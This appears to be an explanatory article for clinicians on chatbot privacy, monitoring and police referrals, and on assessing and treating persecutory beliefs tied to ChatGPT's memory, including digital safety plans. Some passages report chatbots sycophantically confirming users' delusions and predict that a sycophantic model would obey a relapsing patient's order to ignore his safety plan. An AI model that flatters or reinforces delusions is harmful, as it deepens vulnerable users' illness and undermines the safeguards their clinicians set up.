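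Strangers may also read some chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. A contractor could read about a woman's deaf ear without knowing who she is, which is very different from someone following her in particular.

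People she knows may have more access than the contractors. Administrators of a workplace ChatGPT account can see what employees type. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. A partner who knows the password can read the chat history.

Chats can also influence advertising. OpenAI personalises ads for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings, and advertisers may send it information about purchases. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, ads are personalised using the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier interactions with ads. If a man tells ChatGPT that he has bought a puppy and later sees an ad there for dog food, the ad may well be connected to the chat.

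### When OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI monitors chats for misuse. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described a case in which an automated system flagged an account. Human reviewers then decided whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

The letter followed a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without referring her to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so it may refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the account it banned.

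OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). Cox estimates that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so this is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison.

Police can also ask the company for a user's chats. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives American police the content of chats, except in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. It normally tells the user first, but the law can forbid this, and OpenAI may also decide not to if telling the user could endanger someone. Clinicians therefore can't promise patients that they would have heard about an investigation.

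A persecutory belief could lead to a police referral. Suppose the man who thinks his neighbour is filming him types, "If he points that camera at me again, I'll kill him." OpenAI's reviewers might read this and tell the police, in which case his fear of being watched would have led to people actually watching him.

### One remark, two patients

Carol and Denise are invented. As in the restaurant example, ChatGPT has mentioned each woman's good ear, and each has forgotten telling it about her hearing. Two weeks later, each describes this to a psychologist.

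Carol thinks ChatGPT has been listening through her phone's microphone and has worked out which ear she uses for calls. This is wrong and rather far-fetched. Denise thinks her manager is reading her chats, which is quite possible if she uses a workplace account.

| What the psychologist asks about | Carol | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | "They want to sell me a hearing aid." | "He wants me out of my job." |
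| Conviction | About 60% sure | Completely sure |
| Openness to other explanations | "I suppose I could have told it." | When she learns that her manager can't open her personal account: "Then he's paid somebody at OpenAI." |
| Preoccupation | Thought about it for an evening | Rereads her chats for hours every night |
| Distress | Annoyed | Frightened and barely sleeping |
| Effect on life | Turned off the microphone | Has stopped going to meetings |

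Carol's explanation is less plausible than Denise's, but Denise is probably the one who needs treatment. Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to give more weight to conviction, preoccupation, distress, effect on the person's life and other signs of psychosis than to how plausible a belief sounds. Technology now allows kinds of monitoring that would have seemed bizarre ten years ago. The current edition of the DSM no longer requires the delusions in delusional disorder to be about things that could happen in real life.

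The psychologist still needs some technical knowledge, at least enough to ask Denise what kind of account she has. If it is a work account, she could reasonably suspect that her manager can read her chats, but she would need a further reason to think he was using them against her.

Her claim about his intentions makes her belief persecutory. Her reaction to the news about her account is the best sign that it may be a delusion, because she made the plot bigger to fit a fact that counted against it. But no single answer settles whether a belief is a delusion, and many patients will fall somewhere between Carol and Denise. A woman whose violent former husband knows her password may be right that she is being watched, even if she is certain, terrified and unable to think about anything else.

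The psychologist should also ask Denise what she plans to do about her manager. Stein-Erik Soelberg came to suspect his mother, whom he lived with.

### What to ask about the chatbot

Bokhari and colleagues recommend asking every new patient about devices, social media and beliefs about surveillance, as routinely as clinicians ask about drugs and recent stress. They also suggest asking what experience the patient had with technology before becoming ill, because both inexperience and intense, isolated use seem to make people vulnerable.

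Dohnány and colleagues propose questions about chatbots in seven areas. The table lists the questions in shortened form, with suggestions in the last column of what the answers could reveal about a persecutory belief.

| Area | What to ask | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How often do you use it? | Whether it is costing the patient sleep |
| Personalisation | Have you given it instructions, or personal information that it remembers? | Whether the patient knows it has a memory |
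| Relationship | Is it a tool, a companion or something else? Do you talk to family and friends less? | Who else could offer an ordinary explanation |
| Symptoms | Do you tell it about symptoms or unusual experiences? How does it reply? | Whether it may have saved the suspicion |
| Beliefs | Has it confirmed something that other people doubted? | Whether the patient treats it as a second opinion |
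| Decisions | Have you acted on its advice? Has it told you to do anything? | Whether it has encouraged checking or a confrontation |
| Dependence | Could you live without it? | How hard it would be to take a break |

These questions are mostly meant to detect whether a patient trusts a chatbot too much, and Denise could answer all of them without mentioning her manager. A clinician could also ask, "Has it ever brought up something you didn't remember telling it? How do you think it knew?" This wording allows for an ordinary explanation as well as a frightening one.

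Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest asking whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Hudon and Stip consider long, late-night and solitary use likely risk factors that a patient can change. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these questions identify patients at risk.

### Treating the belief

Cognitive behavioural therapy has the strongest evidence as a treatment for persecutory beliefs, according to Bokhari and colleagues. The therapist helps the patient notice unhelpful habits of reasoning and test whether a feared event happens. Denise's therapist might start with her worry and sleep before discussing the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest similar early steps, including limiting chatbot use, cutting down on drugs or alcohol, and getting help from relatives who know the warning signs.

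Bokhari and colleagues found no evidence that antipsychotics work differently when a delusion involves technology. But the delusion may affect how a doctor should monitor the treatment. A patient who fears surveillance may refuse an electronic device that records when he takes his tablets. A long-acting injection could avoid the need for the device, if there is also a clinical reason to choose it.

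Explaining the technology may help, though Bokhari and colleagues know of no trial of this in people with technology delusions. Dohnány and colleagues suggest teaching patients to see a chatbot as a system that plays roles. This could help someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, but Denise might take it to mean that her manager wrote the script. It may be better to tell her that the system saved something she typed and added it to a later question.

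Turning off the chatbot's memory could help either woman. For Carol, it would be an ordinary privacy choice, but if Denise did it to keep her manager out, it could become a safety-seeking behaviour.

### Reading the memory list together

One of the patients described by Bell and colleagues gave up a delusion about the internet after using the internet with a therapist to test it. Denise and her psychologist could try something similar with her chatbot's memory list. This is an untested extension of the method, and it could go as follows:

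1. Before they open the list, Denise writes down what she expects to find. If her manager is feeding the chatbot information, it should know things she never gave it, such as what he said in a private meeting. If it is repeating what she told it, the frightening remarks should lead back to her own chats.
2. They check whether anyone else uses the account and whether she has connected it to her email, since either could explain a detail she never typed. They also agree that a missing entry won't count for or against her manager, because ChatGPT's list is incomplete.
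3. Denise chooses the two or three remarks that frightened her most. She holds the phone, and the psychologist doesn't take screenshots.
4. They look for the source of each remark and read her original message where they can find it.
5. She compares the results with her prediction and rates her conviction again.

A fall in her conviction from 100% to 85% would be worthwhile progress, because she would have begun to consider that she might be wrong. If they find chats that she didn't write, the psychologist should take that seriously and help her change the password, since somebody else may be using her account.

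Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reading chat excerpts with patients for another reason, to understand how the chatbot may have reinforced a belief. If ChatGPT had agreed with Denise about her manager for weeks, those conversations would be more useful to read than a list of saved memories.

The exercise could make things worse if Denise is acutely ill. After several nights without sleep, she might read "User is deaf in her left ear" as an entry from her manager's file on her. It would be better to wait until she can at least consider another explanation. She should also read the list alone first, because it may contain something she doesn't want the psychologist to know.

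The test could also become a habit, like reading a recall log. Bokhari and colleagues list checking and reassurance seeking among the things that keep technology delusions going, so Denise and the psychologist should agree beforehand to do the test once. If she wants to repeat it, they can talk about what she is afraid of finding.

### A safety plan for the chatbot

Many people who have had psychosis write a relapse plan with their clinician while they are well. Morrin and colleagues propose extending this to chatbots with a "digital safety plan", which Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes in some detail. The patient writes instructions for the chatbot, ideally with a clinician. The man who feared his neighbour's camera might write this one after he has recovered:

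| Part of the plan | What he writes |
|---|---|
| Themes of past delusions | Neighbours filming me, cameras hidden in the house |
| Early warning signs | Sleeping under four hours, not answering my sister, asking about cameras again and again |
| Permission to intervene | "If you notice two of these, stop helping me look for cameras and show me my message." |
| Message to himself | "You wrote this in March, when you were well. Last time, the camera was a bird feeder. Ring your sister before you do anything else." |

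Morrin and colleagues call the last part an anchoring message. Because he wrote it himself, he might recognise the words and the episode they describe, even if he dismisses a warning from a chatbot or a doctor.

The plan has to be in the chatbot's context when the warning signs appear, perhaps a year after he wrote it. He could paste it into every new session, but he is least likely to do so when he is becoming ill, so in practice the plan needs persistent memory. Memory could also help the chatbot detect a relapse by showing that he has asked about hidden cameras in five separate sessions in a week, when a single question would mean little.

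Memory might protect some of the people it could also harm. A July 2026 abstract of *Delusions by design?* contains both ideas. It reports that memory features and sycophancy reinforced conviction in about 15 cases, and it recommends that clinicians and patients write digital safety plans together. The cases came from published case reports and the media, so they can't show how much memory contributed. The two ideas are compatible because the effect of memory probably depends on what the system stores. The delusion could grow stronger if the system stores "User's neighbour is filming him" and weaker if it stores the message about the bird feeder.

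Morrin and colleagues also suggest that a predictable, unthreatening chatbot could draw some people with schizophrenia away from imagined arguments with a persecutor. The idea is speculative and unlikely to work for someone who thinks the chatbot is the persecutor.

### What could go wrong with the plan

A system that searches memories by meaning might not retrieve the plan when it matters, for example if the man asks for a soup recipe and mentions that he hasn't slept. The plan would be more reliable if it were stored in the instructions that the system adds to every context. Even then, he might use a different chatbot or a temporary chat that doesn't use his saved memories.

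Once he is convinced that the camera is real, he might also withdraw his permission by deleting the plan or telling the chatbot to ignore it, and a sycophantic model would probably obey. He and his clinician should decide in advance what the chatbot should do if this happens, though a company might not let an old instruction override a new one.

The plan should have the chatbot show him his message and suggest calling his sister. The chatbot should not tell him that the camera is imaginary, because his neighbour might really install one someday.

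The plan also gives a company a list of his symptoms. He can reduce the risk by leaving out his diagnosis and, on a Free or Go account, by turning off personalised ads first. A larger problem is that the plan relies on a machine to watch him for signs of illness, which he may tolerate while he is well but not once he fears surveillance. Some patients might do better with a paper plan that a relative keeps.

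*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, proposes a nearly opposite "digital safety care plan", which restricts the patient's access to chatbots during acute psychosis, where there is a clinical need and after discussion with the patient. The two plans could work together if the man's message to himself ended with "Now close this app until you've seen the doctor."

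No trial of the plan by Morrin and colleagues appears to have been published. In their 2026 paper in The Lancet Psychiatry, they call for users and clinicians to help design protections, according to Sim on the technology news site Digit. NICE, which advises the health service in England, has conditionally recommended two related tools, SlowMo for distressing thoughts or paranoia and CareLoop for monitoring symptoms to prevent relapse. A trained mental health professional must deliver or support them, and the companies must keep collecting evidence.

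Researchers could first test the chatbot on simulated users who show the warning signs gradually over many sessions, and count how often it intervenes too late or without good reason. If it did well, they could randomly assign patients who have recovered from psychosis to an ordinary relapse plan or to one that also covers chatbots. They would need to measure how soon patients got help and how many relapsed, and ask patients whether the plan had made them feel watched.
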